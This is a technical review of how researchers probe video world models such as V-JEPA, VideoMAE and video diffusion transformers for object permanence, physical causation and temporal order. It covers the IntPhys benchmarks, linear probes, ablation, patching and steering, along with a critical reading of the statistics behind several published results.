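# Locating representations of causality and object persistence inside video models

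## What is being looked for inside a video model, and with which tools

A video world model is a neural network that has learned from video to predict how a scene will change. A robot can use one to compare actions before taking any, and researchers also use them to simulate traffic for self-driving cars. Beyond that, the term is loosely defined. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from one state to the next, built with finite computing power, and acknowledges that the field has no consensus on what such a model should predict. It also warns that a model can generate striking video but work poorly for control because it fails to track hidden objects or cause and effect.

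Realistic output is weak evidence of whether a video model represents physical laws. A video looks real as long as its motions resemble those in the training footage, and Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that a network can achieve this without representing matter as impenetrable or momentum as conserved. Researchers have therefore started to record models' activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer while it processes a video, and to test what information about the scene they contain. Three kinds of information matter a good deal for a model meant to help with planning: that a hidden object still exists, that one physical event causes another, and that events have an order.

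### Permanence, causation and order

Object permanence is the expectation that an object continues to exist while it is out of sight. One can test a model for it with two videos in which a screen rises in front of a ball and then lowers, revealing the ball in one video and bare floor in the other. If the model's prediction error is no larger for the bare floor, the model lacks permanence, at least for scenes like that one. Following an object that stays in view is a different and easier skill because it needs no memory. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes permanence, which rules out objects that vanish or appear from nowhere, from continuity, which rules out objects that teleport. A test with a screen often involves both.

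Physical causation means that one event brings about another, as when a rolling shopping trolley hits a parked one and the parked one starts to move. Garrido and colleagues describe a violation of this, in which an object stays still when a similar moving object hits it. A model lacks the concept of causation if its prediction error is no higher for a video of this violation than for one of a normal collision. Passing this test is less informative than failing it, because a model could have learned only that an object usually starts to move when another comes close. A sharper test stops the moving object just short of the other. If the model still predicts that the second object will move, it has learned that closeness usually precedes motion but not that the collision causes it.

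The word "causal" is easy to misread here because it has several technical uses. "Causal attention" means only that a frame can draw on earlier frames but not later ones, and "causal prediction" means predicting later frames from earlier ones. A "causal intervention" is a change an experimenter makes to the network. A model can use causal attention, make causal predictions and undergo causal interventions without representing collisions.

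Temporal order covers which events in a video come before which, and whether the video runs forwards. A video of milk being poured into tea is clearly running backwards if the milk separates from the tea and rises into the jug. The obvious test is to shuffle or reverse the frames. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) applies a shuffled-video test to the internal layers of video encoders. If nothing in a model's activations distinguishes the shuffled video from the original, the model has lost the order. The choice of video matters because some motion obeys the same physics in both directions. For example, a model that treats forward and reversed videos of a ball rolling at steady speed over a smooth floor alike has made no mistake.

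### Infants, impossible events and the IntPhys benchmark

Most of these tests come from experiments on babies. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, a psychologist shows an infant two nearly identical scenes, one of which contains something impossible, and measures how long the infant looks at each. Psychologists interpret longer looking at the impossible scene as surprise. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) summarises the results, which place object permanence and continuous paths at two to four months, support and causality at around six, and gravity and the conservation of momentum in collisions between eight and ten. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a 1985 experiment by Baillargeon and colleagues that found permanence at five months. Critics of this interpretation object that an infant may simply prefer the look of one scene. Garrido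 and colleagues note that experimenters partly reduce this risk by first letting the infant get used to similar scenes.

For a model, prediction error replaces looking time as the measure, and the literature calls this error "surprise". The old objection to looking time still applies, since a network may predict one film worse than another only because the first has more edges or faster motion. The films therefore have to match in everything except the violation of physics.

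Riochet and colleagues built IntPhys around that requirement, using a game engine. IntPhys has three blocks: object permanence, shape constancy (a rigid object keeps its shape) and spatio-temporal continuity. A simple permanence scene starts with one or two objects. A screen rises until it covers them completely, then lowers to reveal one or two objects. The combinations give two possible films, in which the number of objects stays the same (1→1 and 2→2), and two impossible films, in which it changes (1→2 and 2→1). Together, the two possible films contain exactly the same frames as the two impossible ones, joined differently.

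This has an arithmetic consequence that is easy to overlook. Suppose a scoring method gives every frame a number and adds the numbers up. Because the frames are the same, the scores must satisfy

score(1→1) + score(2→2) = score(1→2) + score(2→1).

If one possible film ranks above both impossible ones, the other possible film must rank below both. The other orderings give the same total, so, ties aside, such a method gets exactly two of the four possible-versus-impossible comparisons right. A linear readout of the raw pixels is a method of this kind, so the test's design keeps it at chance (50%), however much information the pixels contain. To beat chance, a method has to compare the frames before the screen with those after it.

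Most studies use the small development set because its labels are public. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) lists 360 videos in 90 scenes, and *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) lists 180 possible and 180 impossible videos. Xie and Alanwar report accuracy over 360 pairs. The number of pairs equals the number of videos because each scene has two possible and two impossible videos, and matching each possible video with each impossible one gives four pairs per scene. Some authors match the videos one to one instead. Garrido and colleagues base their statistics on 60 comparisons for each of the three properties, which suggests 180 pairs.

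These counts differ from those in the benchmark's own paper, which describes 18 scenarios with 20 renderings each. That makes 360 films per block and 1,080 in all, so the set people actually use seems to be a third of that size. The figures for the private test set also disagree. The benchmark paper gives 3,600 films per block, whereas *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (Riochet, Sivic and colleagues, 2020) reports 12,960 altogether.

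Scores depend heavily on the rule for counting a success. Under the pairwise rule, a model only has to identify which of two matched videos is impossible, and guessing scores 50%. Judging each video alone is harder, because a cluttered but possible scene can produce more error than a simple impossible one. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts a scene only if every possible clip outranks every impossible one. Random scores would manage that in one scene out of six. The paper applies this rule to *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which keeps its predecessor's arrangement of four videos but uses more complex settings. When IntPhys 2 came out, most models scored at chance on it, and people were close to perfect.

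IntPhys doesn't test collisions, so a high score on it is not evidence about how a model handles physical causation. Riochet and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark works like a software unit test. It checks one basic concept at a time, and a system can pass without being able to use the concept.

### Four kinds of video model

V-JEPA, from Meta, learns by predicting missing parts of a video, but it predicts them as vectors and never as pixels. The video first goes through a grid that cuts it into tubelets, blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep. A clip of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels yields 1,568 of them, and each becomes a token, one vector. During training a mask covers large areas of the picture, usually for the whole length of the clip. The encoder E turns the visible tokens into more abstract vectors. A smaller network, the predictor P, receives those vectors and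 infers the ones that belong in the gaps. For the correct answer, a second encoder E′ processes the full video. Training then reduces the distance

‖ P(E(visible part)) − E′(hidden part) ‖₁,

where the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. E′ is a slow-moving average of past versions of E, which helps to keep the system from mapping every video to the same vector. Since the target is a vector that the model itself has learned to make, the encoder can drop details nobody could predict, such as the flicker of leaves. After training, one can feed in the first few frames, let the predictor infer the vectors of later ones, and measure how far off they are. That distance is V-JEPA's surprise.

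VideoMAE also splits video into tubelets and hides most of them, but its decoder predicts the missing pixels, with brightness rescaled within each patch. All texture detail therefore counts towards its training error. Most users keep only the encoder after training. Researchers often compare the two systems because their designs are so similar. A difference between them may come from predicting vectors rather than pixels, although training data and model size usually differ as well.

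A diffusion transformer generates video. Wan, LTX and CogVideoX are openly available examples. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses video into a smaller block of numbers, the clean latent. In Ghorbani's setting for Wan 2.1, 97 frames of 256 by 256 pixels become 25 time steps of 32 by 32 positions with 16 numbers each, about 47 times fewer numbers than the pixels had. Generation begins with pure noise of that shape. At each step the transformer takes in the noisy latent Z and the time t, which runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (clean), and puts out a velocity v, the direction in which to move:

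Z_next = Z + Δt · v(Z, t).

After the last step, the autoencoder turns the latent back into pixels. At every step, the model's clean estimate of the finished sample can be computed by taking all the remaining time in one step, Z + (1 − t) · v. The generator did not make the IntPhys videos, so it has no activations for them. To test it on IntPhys, researchers either add noise to the clean latent of the test video or, as Esmati and colleagues do, run the sampler backwards from that latent.

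Autoregressive video models predict video piece by piece, as language models predict text. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict1 converts the video into discrete codes from a fixed vocabulary, compressing it eightfold in time and sixteenfold in both height and width, and then predicts each code from all the earlier ones. Surprise can be measured by the probability the model assigns to the code that actually came next, with a lower probability meaning greater surprise. At 7.5 frames a second, each compressed time step covers 1.07 seconds, so an event shorter than that can fall within a single step.

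### Probes and what keeps them honest

The commonest tool is the linear probe, a very small model that tries to read a stated property from the activations of a large one. The large model stays frozen. For each video, the researcher averages the token vectors of one layer into a single vector h and fits

ŷ = W h + b.

For a yes-or-no property such as "possible or impossible", W is a single row of weights w, and the probability of "impossible" is 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Fitting changes only the weights and the offset b. Fitting a probe at every layer shows how deep into the network the property becomes readable. A property is decodable by a given kind of probe if that probe can read it on videos it was not fitted on. Averaging over tokens can erase information about place and time, so Joseph and colleagues also use a more flexible probe that keeps the tokens separate.

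Probes tend to give overly favorable results. In Alam's experiments on a small VideoMAE, the vector h has 768 entries and the training set has only 216 videos, so a probe has more adjustable weights than examples and can fit almost any labelling of the training data.

So the test scenes must be different from the training scenes. On IntPhys, that means keeping all four videos of a scene on the same side of the split, as Ghorbani does. If three of the four are in the training set, two of them share a label and the missing video has the other label. A probe that has memorised the scene will tend to get the missing video wrong, so a score clearly below 50% is a warning sign of this leak. Alam got some accuracies below 50%. He attributes them to having too few videos relative to dimensions, and when this happens, he reverses the probe and reports one minus the accuracy. Whatever the cause, a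 probe fitted to pure noise would also average above 50% under that rule, so 50% is no longer chance level.

Shuffling the "possible" and "impossible" labels at random and repeating the entire procedure gives a better baseline. Ghorbani did this a thousand times on IntPhys with features of the compressed video. The pairwise score averaged 49.9%, as expected, but one shuffle in twenty reached 56.7% or more. A 55% result on a set this small could therefore easily be due to chance.

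Control tasks come in two forms. Ghorbani uses the term as Hewitt and Liang do in their work on language models, to mean training the same probe to learn something arbitrary. If the probe succeeds, its success on the real property is partly due to memorising. Joseph and colleagues instead use real tasks, including counting objects and classifying still images, to check whether a pattern across layers is specific to physics or appears in every task.

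An input baseline applies the probe to the network's input. If the score is the same as on a layer, the layers have added nothing. A higher score on a layer is weaker evidence that the layers have added something. A layer computes its activations from the input, so it cannot hold more information about the scene than the input does, but it can make that information easier to extract. When a linear probe fails on the input and succeeds on a layer, the network has made the signal readable by a linear probe, but the signal may already have been in the input in another form. On IntPhys, the sum over frames shows that a linear probe on the raw frames could not have found the signal. Conditional probing, which measures what a layer adds to a well-decoded baseline, is one response to this problem.

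Null results need checking too. Ghorbani plants an artificial signal of known size in the activations and reruns the analysis. If the method misses the planted signal, its failure to find a real one is weak evidence that none exists.

### Interventions

A probe decodes information from a network's activations without changing them. Testing whether the network uses that information requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on later computation.

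Ablation removes or damages part of a model's computation. Joseph and colleagues stopped tokens in certain layers from using information from nearby tokens, then compared how much this harmed physics judgements and still-image classification. The comparison matters because enough damage will ruin any ability. Esmati and colleagues instead added noise, replacing a block's output h with h + α · σ(h) · ε, where ε is random, σ(h) is the spread of the values within each token and α sets the strength. Scaling by σ(h) makes a given α comparable between blocks whose activations differ in size.

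Patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Suppose one video shows a ball going behind a screen and a matched video has no ball. Researchers run the network on the second video but, at one layer, replace the activations of the tokens in the screen region with those from the first. If the network then predicts a ball, the copied activations contained enough information to produce that prediction. Minimal pairs, which are videos that differ in a single respect, make the result easier to interpret because the patch then transfers little other information.

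Steering pushes activations in a chosen direction. Alam takes the weights w of a plausibility probe at layer 5 of VideoMAE, scales them to length one and adds α times the result to every token. The probe's verdict swings to "impossible" for positive α and to "possible" for negative α. Unfortunately the readout is that same probe, and

w · (h + α w/‖w‖) + b = (w · h + b) + α‖w‖.

When the push and the probe are both at layer 5, the probe's reading must rise by α‖w‖, whatever the rest of the network does. A probe at layer 5 also cannot register anything that happens at later layers, so the finding that pushes at layers 6 to 11 have no effect does not support Alam's conclusion that the physics representation sits at layer 5 and earlier. A convincing steering experiment measures the effect downstream, in a prediction or a generated video, and compares it with the effect of a random push of the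 same size.

### Decodable but unused

A toy network shows why probes and interventions can disagree. It has two internal numbers. One, a, is 1 if a ball went behind the screen and 0 if none did. The other, c, is the brightness of the floor, say 0.3. The network predicts how bright the spot behind the screen will be once the screen comes down, by the rule

ŷ = 0 · a + c.

A probe with weight 1 on a, weight 0 on c and an offset of −0.5 correctly identifies whether the ball is present every time. But in a run where the ball did go behind the screen, setting a to 0 leaves the network's prediction at 0.3. The network predicts bare floor with or without the ball, so it doesn't use the information the probe decodes. With the rule ŷ = 0.5 · a + c, the same ablation lowers the prediction from 0.8 to 0.3. The probe scores 100% on both networks, so its score doesn't show which one uses the ball's presence.

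Ablation can also mislead. If the network has a spare copy of a, called a′, and computes ŷ = 0.5 · max(a, a′) + c, setting a to 0 changes nothing, even though the network depends on information about the ball. Conversely, a crude ablation can exaggerate a component's importance by producing activations that never occur in normal operation and disrupting everything downstream. Ghorbani points to "amnesic probing", by Elazar and colleagues, as a more targeted approach that removes one decodable property from the activations and measures the change in behaviour.

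Something close to the toy case occurs in a real model, V-JEPA 2. Xie and Alanwar gave it rendered scenes in which a box closes over a ball. A probe on the encoder identified what was in the closed box with an accuracy between 0.91 and 1.00 throughout the 3.5 seconds they examined. They then applied the same probe to the predictor's output for the same region. It detected the ball in 2% of scenes half a second after the box had closed, and in none after that.

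## Surprise at impossible videos: the V-JEPA experiments

The predictor that lost the boxed ball comes from the same family of models as V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues reported that V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs with no training on the task. They took this as evidence against the "core knowledge" hypothesis in psychology, which holds that people understand objects partly through innate systems. The strength of that evidence depends on how they turned prediction error into a score.

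### From prediction error to a score

The main model learned from about two million videos in three collections. HowTo100M supplied 1.2 million tutorials, roughly 15 years of footage. Kinetics-710 added 650,000 ten-second clips of human activities, and Something-Something-v2 contributed about 200,000 short clips of simple motions such as throwing something. V-JEPA processed at most three seconds of video at a time.

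For the test, the researchers hid the end of the clip rather than regions running all the way through it. In the notation of the training formula, surprise at starting frame t is

S_t = ‖ P(E(first C frames from t)) − E′(next M frames) ‖₁.

E′ processes the whole window of C + M frames, but only its vectors for the last M frames are used. On IntPhys, a window has 16 frames and lasts about 2.1 seconds. With C = 2, the model receives about a quarter of a second of video and predicts the rest.

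To score a pair, the researchers averaged S_t over each video and labelled the one with the higher average "impossible". The differences are tiny. In the permanence scenes, average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. Scenes differed from each other by more than that, so the videos in each pair must be closely matched. For judging a single video, the maximum of S_t worked better, since uneventful stretches don't affect it.

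The choice of context length, C, is a weak point. On GRASP and InfLevel-lab, the other two benchmarks, Garrido and colleagues reported accuracy on each property at whichever context length scored best on the test videos. They did this for every model, so the comparisons are fair, but the scores are upper limits. On IntPhys they avoided the problem by taking the smallest surprise over all context lengths at each starting frame. They found that fixing C at two frames lowered V-JEPA's accuracy only a little. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports much lower accuracy for the original V-JEPA on GRASP with two context frames, 50.7% against the 66% Garrido's team obtained. The two groups may have used different checkpoints, so the choice of context length may not explain the whole gap.

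### Results by property

Overall accuracy was 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP (about 4,000 simulated videos) and 62% on InfLevel-lab (about 4,000 videos of real objects). For the breakdown by property, the researchers trained a smaller V-JEPA five times on HowTo100M alone and compared it with 20 untrained networks, whose weights were random. These are the properties on which training made a statistically significant difference:

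| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel-lab | Object permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

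The untrained networks score close to 50% on IntPhys, as expected from its matched design, but up to 58% on GRASP, so GRASP pairs must differ in low-level ways that even networks with random weights can detect.

V-JEPA showed no significant gain on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP. The collision result matters most here because collision is the closest these experiments come to testing physical causation, and GRASP is the only one of the three benchmarks that includes it. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate was too low, that collisions are rare in the training videos, or that a learner has to handle objects to understand how they interact.

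V-JEPA also failed on gravity and solidity in InfLevel-lab, but this was because its short window leaves out the introductory clip those tests depend on, which shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom. When the researchers relabelled the videos as if every cup had a bottom, V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of the untrained networks, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when shown both videos and asked which one broke the laws of physics. These language models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

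Garrido and colleagues concluded from the contrast with VideoMAEv2 that the key is predicting learned vectors rather than pixels. However, Bordes and colleagues later reported in *IntPhys 2* that Cosmos-Predict1 scored 85.4% on the same benchmark, the original IntPhys. They class Cosmos as a pixel predictor because its codes come from an autoencoder built for generating images. Unlike VideoMAEv2, Cosmos is trained to predict the future, so the training task may matter as much as the kind of target.

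The result is also inconsistent for V-JEPA 2, which was trained on far more video. Bordes and colleagues report a score of 87.2%. Using two context frames, Xie and Alanwar measured 61.4%, 84.2% and 54.2% for its three sizes, and the largest model scored lowest. They also retrained the predictor in different ways and found that its accuracy on IntPhys did not correspond to whether it retained a hidden object.

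On the private IntPhys test set, V-JEPA's error on matched pairs of videos was below 0.3% for every property, while people's ranged from 12.5% to 30%. V-JEPA's advantage shrinks when each video is judged alone. The error is then the chance that a random possible video ranks as more surprising than a random impossible one. For permanence, it was 19% for V-JEPA and 24% for people. For breaks in continuity behind a screen, it was 44% for V-JEPA and 47% for people, hardly better than guessing. The single-video figures are more relevant to monitoring a robot, because a robot has no matched possible video to compare with its camera feed.

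### How much data, and how large a model

The researchers retrained V-JEPA on each collection separately. It performed almost at chance when trained only on Something-Something-v2, above chance on Kinetics, and best on HowTo100M. They then cut HowTo100M down while keeping total viewing time at the equivalent of 30 years. With 0.1% of the videos, or 128 hours repeated about two thousand times, accuracy stayed above 70% on all three IntPhys properties. A model with 115 million parameters still exceeded 85% accuracy.

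Changing what the mask hides made little difference to IntPhys accuracy. Hiding random patches lowered it by about five points, compared with twenty on ordinary video classification. Hiding the last frames as well, which more closely resembles the IntPhys test, seemed to lower accuracy slightly. Both effects could be noise, because accuracy varied between repeated training runs of the same model, with a standard deviation of six to eight points.

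### What a difference in surprise can establish

IntPhys supports a stronger conclusion than a simple pair of videos would. The four films of a scene are made from the same frames joined differently, so a window entirely before or after the join appears in one possible and one impossible film. Its error cancels out over the whole scene, and any accuracy above 50% has to come from windows that cross the join. V-JEPA's predictions for the frames after the join therefore depend on what came before it.

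That is still much less than remembering an object for as long as it stays hidden. Short contexts usually worked best, and Garrido and colleagues suspect that extrapolating from a recent view of an object is easier for the model than recalling one that disappeared early in the context.

The score also adds up errors from the entire picture, so it doesn't show where they occur. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) marked the patches and frames where each violation becomes visible and compared the error there with the overall error. For one V-JEPA model trained on video from infants' head cameras, the two scores gave different answers on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, the overall score was right and the score at the violation was wrong. Another model's accuracy on continuity fell from about 80% to 54% when only the marked patches counted. The accuracy of Meta's larger V-JEPA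 rose from about 68% to 73%, so a good overall score does not always depend on errors in the background.

Prediction error can also depend on the type of motion rather than on whether the motion is possible. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stops at platform height or falls through. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and falling through is possible only at the gap. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for stopping in both settings, so a test using only the gap would have made the model seem to understand support. IntPhys protects against this mistake because each of its outcomes is possible in one video and impossible in another.

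In the same experiment, Hristov and colleagues set a fixed alarm threshold using separate scenes, and it flagged 69% of the normal clips as impossible. They used a single family of rendered scenes, so the rate could be quite different for other scenes.

Even when surprise is high where it should be, it measures only the model's output. A network could produce the same score by keeping a record of each object or by continuing local patterns of texture. Distinguishing between these mechanisms requires probes and interventions.

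### IntPhys 2

By 2025 models were scoring close to the maximum on IntPhys, and Meta released a harder successor. IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, made in a game engine with realistic lighting, and the camera moves in many of them. The main set has 253 scenes of four videos. Another 86 scenes form a held-out set with unpublished labels, and five more are for calibration. The four conditions are permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and structure), continuity and solidity. In one solidity scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. It has to change course if a brick obstacle is in the way and carry straight on if there is none.

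*IntPhys 2* gives these accuracies, in per cent:

| | Main set | Held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 87.2 |
| V-JEPA | 53.8 | 54.7 | 98.3 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 53.2 | – |
| People | 96.4 | 92.4 | – |

The main-set figures are each model's best result from about a dozen runs with different settings. With random guessing on the 506 pairs, the best of twelve independent attempts would score about 53.6%, and V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 did no better than that. V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is harder to attribute to chance, but its single run on the held-out set is weak confirmation because it scored 56.4% on only 172 pairs.

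The gap between the models and people is probably larger than the table shows. People rated one video at a time, while the predictive models compared pairs and scored closer to chance when they had to judge single videos. Bordes and colleagues think memory is a large part of the problem, since objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks. The moving camera can't fully explain the low scores, because the models were also near chance when the camera was fixed.

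Scores from 2026 are only a little higher. In *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), four open video-language models scored 48% to 50% when asked directly and at most 54% when given written notes on similar videos. Probes that Esmati and colleagues trained on labelled videos reached roughly 55% to 68%.

Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) report the highest claimed accuracy, in *GEOPHYS*. They ran each frame through networks trained only on still images and measured how irregularly the resulting vector moved from frame to frame. Four such networks scored between 58.8% and 61.7%, at or slightly above V-JEPA 2's level. A majority vote scored 77.5%, and using the answer of whichever network was most confident scored 93.3%. That last jump is surprisingly large and needs replication. If the four networks made independent errors, at least one would be right on nearly 98% of pairs, so the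 confidence rule would have to pick a correct network almost every time there was one. The single-network scores are still informative, because Internò and colleagues explicitly do not claim that these networks represent physics. If the smoothness of image vectors over time is enough to match V-JEPA 2, a score around 60% on IntPhys 2 is poor evidence of a world model.

### Whether video alone is enough

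Garrido and colleagues hold that predicting natural video in a learned space is enough to produce some intuitive physics. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) question this in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. They argue that infants learn these principles from little data, so the kind of video may matter more than the amount. To test this, they trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of head-camera footage from three children aged 6 to 32 months, and evaluated it on IntPhys 2.

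It scored 50%. V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.73 million hours of video, scored 52%. A VideoMAE trained on SAYCam scored 53%, and Garrido's model, trained on 128 hours, scored 54%. Since neither more footage nor footage closer to a child's experience helped, Su's team concluded that current architectures may need more than visual data, and that they could be missing information about the learner's own movements and actions.

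The experiment supports this only weakly. The models all score between 50% and 54% on the benchmark, too close together to show whether one kind of video teaches more than another. The original IntPhys could have shown a difference, since the 128-hour model does well on it. The amount of training also differed. Xu and Cai calculated from the released files that the SAYCam model had processed about 467,000 clips, or some 260 hours, which is less than one pass through its data. Garrido's models processed about 590 times as many. Su and colleagues acknowledge that SAYCam contains far less than a child sees.

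In the closest thing to a follow-up, Xu and Cai trained V-JEPA on BabyView, a larger head-camera collection of about 868 hours. Training raised accuracy on IntPhys from about 50% to the mid-50s. Accuracy on Physical Concepts, another violation-of-expectation benchmark, ended near 50%. These results fit the sceptical view, but the model was small and had seen only a hundredth as many clips as Meta's V-JEPA.

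The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Garrido's team also suggests that learning about collisions may require acting on objects, and V-JEPA succeeds most clearly on tests of whether objects persist and keep their shape. Neither group trained a model on actions as well as video, so these experiments don't show whether doing so would help.

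## Where video encoders tell possible from impossible motion

Surprise scores are computed after both the encoder and the predictor have run. Joseph and colleagues looked inside the encoder instead. They froze two kinds of encoder, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, and trained a probe at every layer to separate the possible IntPhys videos from the impossible ones. In the early layers, probe accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. About a third of the way through, it jumped to between 85% and 95%, depending on the model. They call this part of the network the Physics Emergence Zone. In V-JEPA 2 Large, which has 24 layers numbered from 0, it lies around layer 8.

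The jump came at the same depth for permanence, shape constancy and continuity. It also appeared in VideoMAEv2, even though Garrido and colleagues had found in surprise tests that the model's prediction errors barely distinguished impossible videos from possible ones. The encoder evidently contains information that lets a trained probe separate the two, but the model's pixel errors don't reflect it. Esmati and colleagues found a similar rise at intermediate depth with their own probes, in both kinds of encoder and in three video generators.

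Probe accuracy fell again towards the output layers. Joseph and colleagues tested whether this matters for prediction by training a new V-JEPA 2 predictor from scratch for each encoder layer and running the surprise test with each. Predictors trained on the middle layers did best, but the one trained on layer 0 also did well, although a probe on that layer had failed. The information was already in the layer 0 activations, and the new predictor learned to extract it. So the zone is where plausibility becomes easy to read, which is a weaker claim than that the network first works it out there. The paper's wording moved towards this weaker claim, from physical variables becoming "accessible" in the zone in the February 2026 preprint to "linearly accessible" in the abstract published in July at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

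### What the jump measures

The jump is sharp partly because of the benchmark's design. The linear probe works on an average of all the tokens in a clip. Near the input, each token depends mainly on its own two frames, so the average is close to a sum over frames, and IntPhys is designed so that no such sum can separate possible from impossible clips better than chance (50%). A linear probe can therefore beat chance only after attention, which lets tokens draw on one another, has combined information from before the screen rose with information from afterwards.

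Joseph and colleagues also fitted probes for several control tasks. Counting objects in CLEVRER (rendered scenes of moving blocks and balls), classifying still images and classifying short action clips showed no jump at one third of the depth, but detecting whether a video's frames had been shuffled did. They conclude that the zone is related to coherence over time and that the jump there is not common to all tasks.

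That seems right, but it makes "physics" a doubtful name for the zone. The tasks with a jump require comparing frames that are far apart, while the others can mostly be solved from single frames or short stretches. None of the controls requires a long comparison without also involving motion. One such control could test whether a coloured light in the corner has the same colour at the end of the clip as at the start. If probe accuracy on that task also jumped at layer 8, the zone would be a place where networks compare distant frames, whatever the frames show.

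### Speed early, direction later

To study motion itself, Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 clips of a ball rolling without friction, seen from above. The clips cover eight directions and seven speeds, with seven starting positions for each combination. In another 280 clips, the ball accelerates. Each clip has 16 frames and lasts two thirds of a second.

Probes could read speed and acceleration from the early layers onwards, but direction became readable only in the zone. Playing a clip backwards reverses direction but doesn't change speed. The amount of change between two frames is a clue to speed whichever frame comes first. To get direction, the network also has to represent the order of the frames.

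Before layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, no single patch's vector was enough to tell where the ball was heading, though a probe on the average of all patches did moderately well. Between layers 7 and 8, individual patches abruptly became sufficient, and a probe trained on one half of the picture began to work on the other half. Direction had changed from a local signal to one available across the frame. Joseph and colleagues compare this to the primate visual cortex, where cells in an early area called V1 respond to motion in a small part of the view and cells in a later area, MT, pool those signals.

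The ball clips may make direction look easier to decode than it is. At the top speed of 7 metres a second, the ball covers 4.7 metres, more than the width of the area where the balls start. A fast ball moving right therefore spends most of the clip on the right, so a probe could partly infer its direction from its position. Direction probes reached an R² (the share of the variation that the probe accounts for) of 0.97 for the single ball. In CLEVRER, where the scenes are more complicated, velocity probes for individual objects reached about 0.35 at best, though R² rose at a similar depth.

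Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, fitted linear probes for 15 kinds of camera movement, such as panning left or tilting up. These were largely readable a fifth of the way into the network, well before the zone, even though playing a video backwards also turns a left pan into a right pan. This is probably because a pan moves every patch the same way, so weak local signals add up in the average, whereas a small ball affects only a few of the 196 patches. If so, the depth at which direction becomes readable depends on how much of the picture moves.

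### Angles between subspaces

Plausibility and direction of motion become readable at the same depth. To investigate whether the network derives one from the other, Joseph and colleagues examined the geometry of its activations. V-JEPA 2 Large represents each token as a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, and the weights of a linear probe define one direction in that space. To find others, they fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another to what was left, and continued until the probes performed close to chance. Together, these directions span a subspace for the probed property.

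Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align, from 0° for a shared direction to 90° for perpendicular directions. The mean principal angle between the plausibility and direction subspaces was 69° to 75° in most layers from the zone onwards. The mean angle between the plausibility and speed subspaces was 80° to 83°.

It would be natural to take 69° as a sign of partial overlap, and to conclude that plausibility has more to do with direction than with speed. Neither follows. For two unrelated subspaces chosen at random, the average squared cosine of the angles is k/d, where k is the number of dimensions of the larger one and d that of the whole space. At layer 8 the direction subspace has 136 dimensions, which gives

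arccos √(136/1024) ≈ 69°.

The measured angle between the direction subspace and plausibility was 69.1°. For the speed subspace, which has 28 dimensions at that layer, the angle expected by chance is 80.5° and the measured angle was 80.7°. Direction is closer to plausibility only because its subspace is larger. Joseph and colleagues make the same comparison by measuring overlap, and find no more overlap than chance would produce.

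They conclude from this that the two abilities don't reuse a shared representation, but the angles aren't enough to establish that. Suppose that a layer compares the ball's direction before and after the screen and stores the result, "consistent" or "inconsistent", in an unused part of the vector. The result would depend entirely on direction, yet its representation would still be perpendicular to that of direction. A more direct test would be to erase the direction subspace at layer 8 and check whether later layers still separate possible from impossible videos.

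### How many dimensions

The number of probes that can be fitted before accuracy falls to chance also estimates how widely a network spreads a property. Joseph and colleagues could fit about 20 probes for plausibility in the zone and 40 to 50 for direction, rising to 80 near the output.

These counts are approximate. The angle calculation at layer 8 used 15 dimensions for plausibility and 136 for direction. The direction count is higher partly because its stopping rule was different and because each direction probe contributes two dimensions, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. Noise also raises the counts. With a few hundred videos and 1,024 dimensions, a fitted probe only approximates the best direction in that space, so removing it leaves some of the signal for the next probe to find, and even a property stored along a single line could take several rounds to erase.

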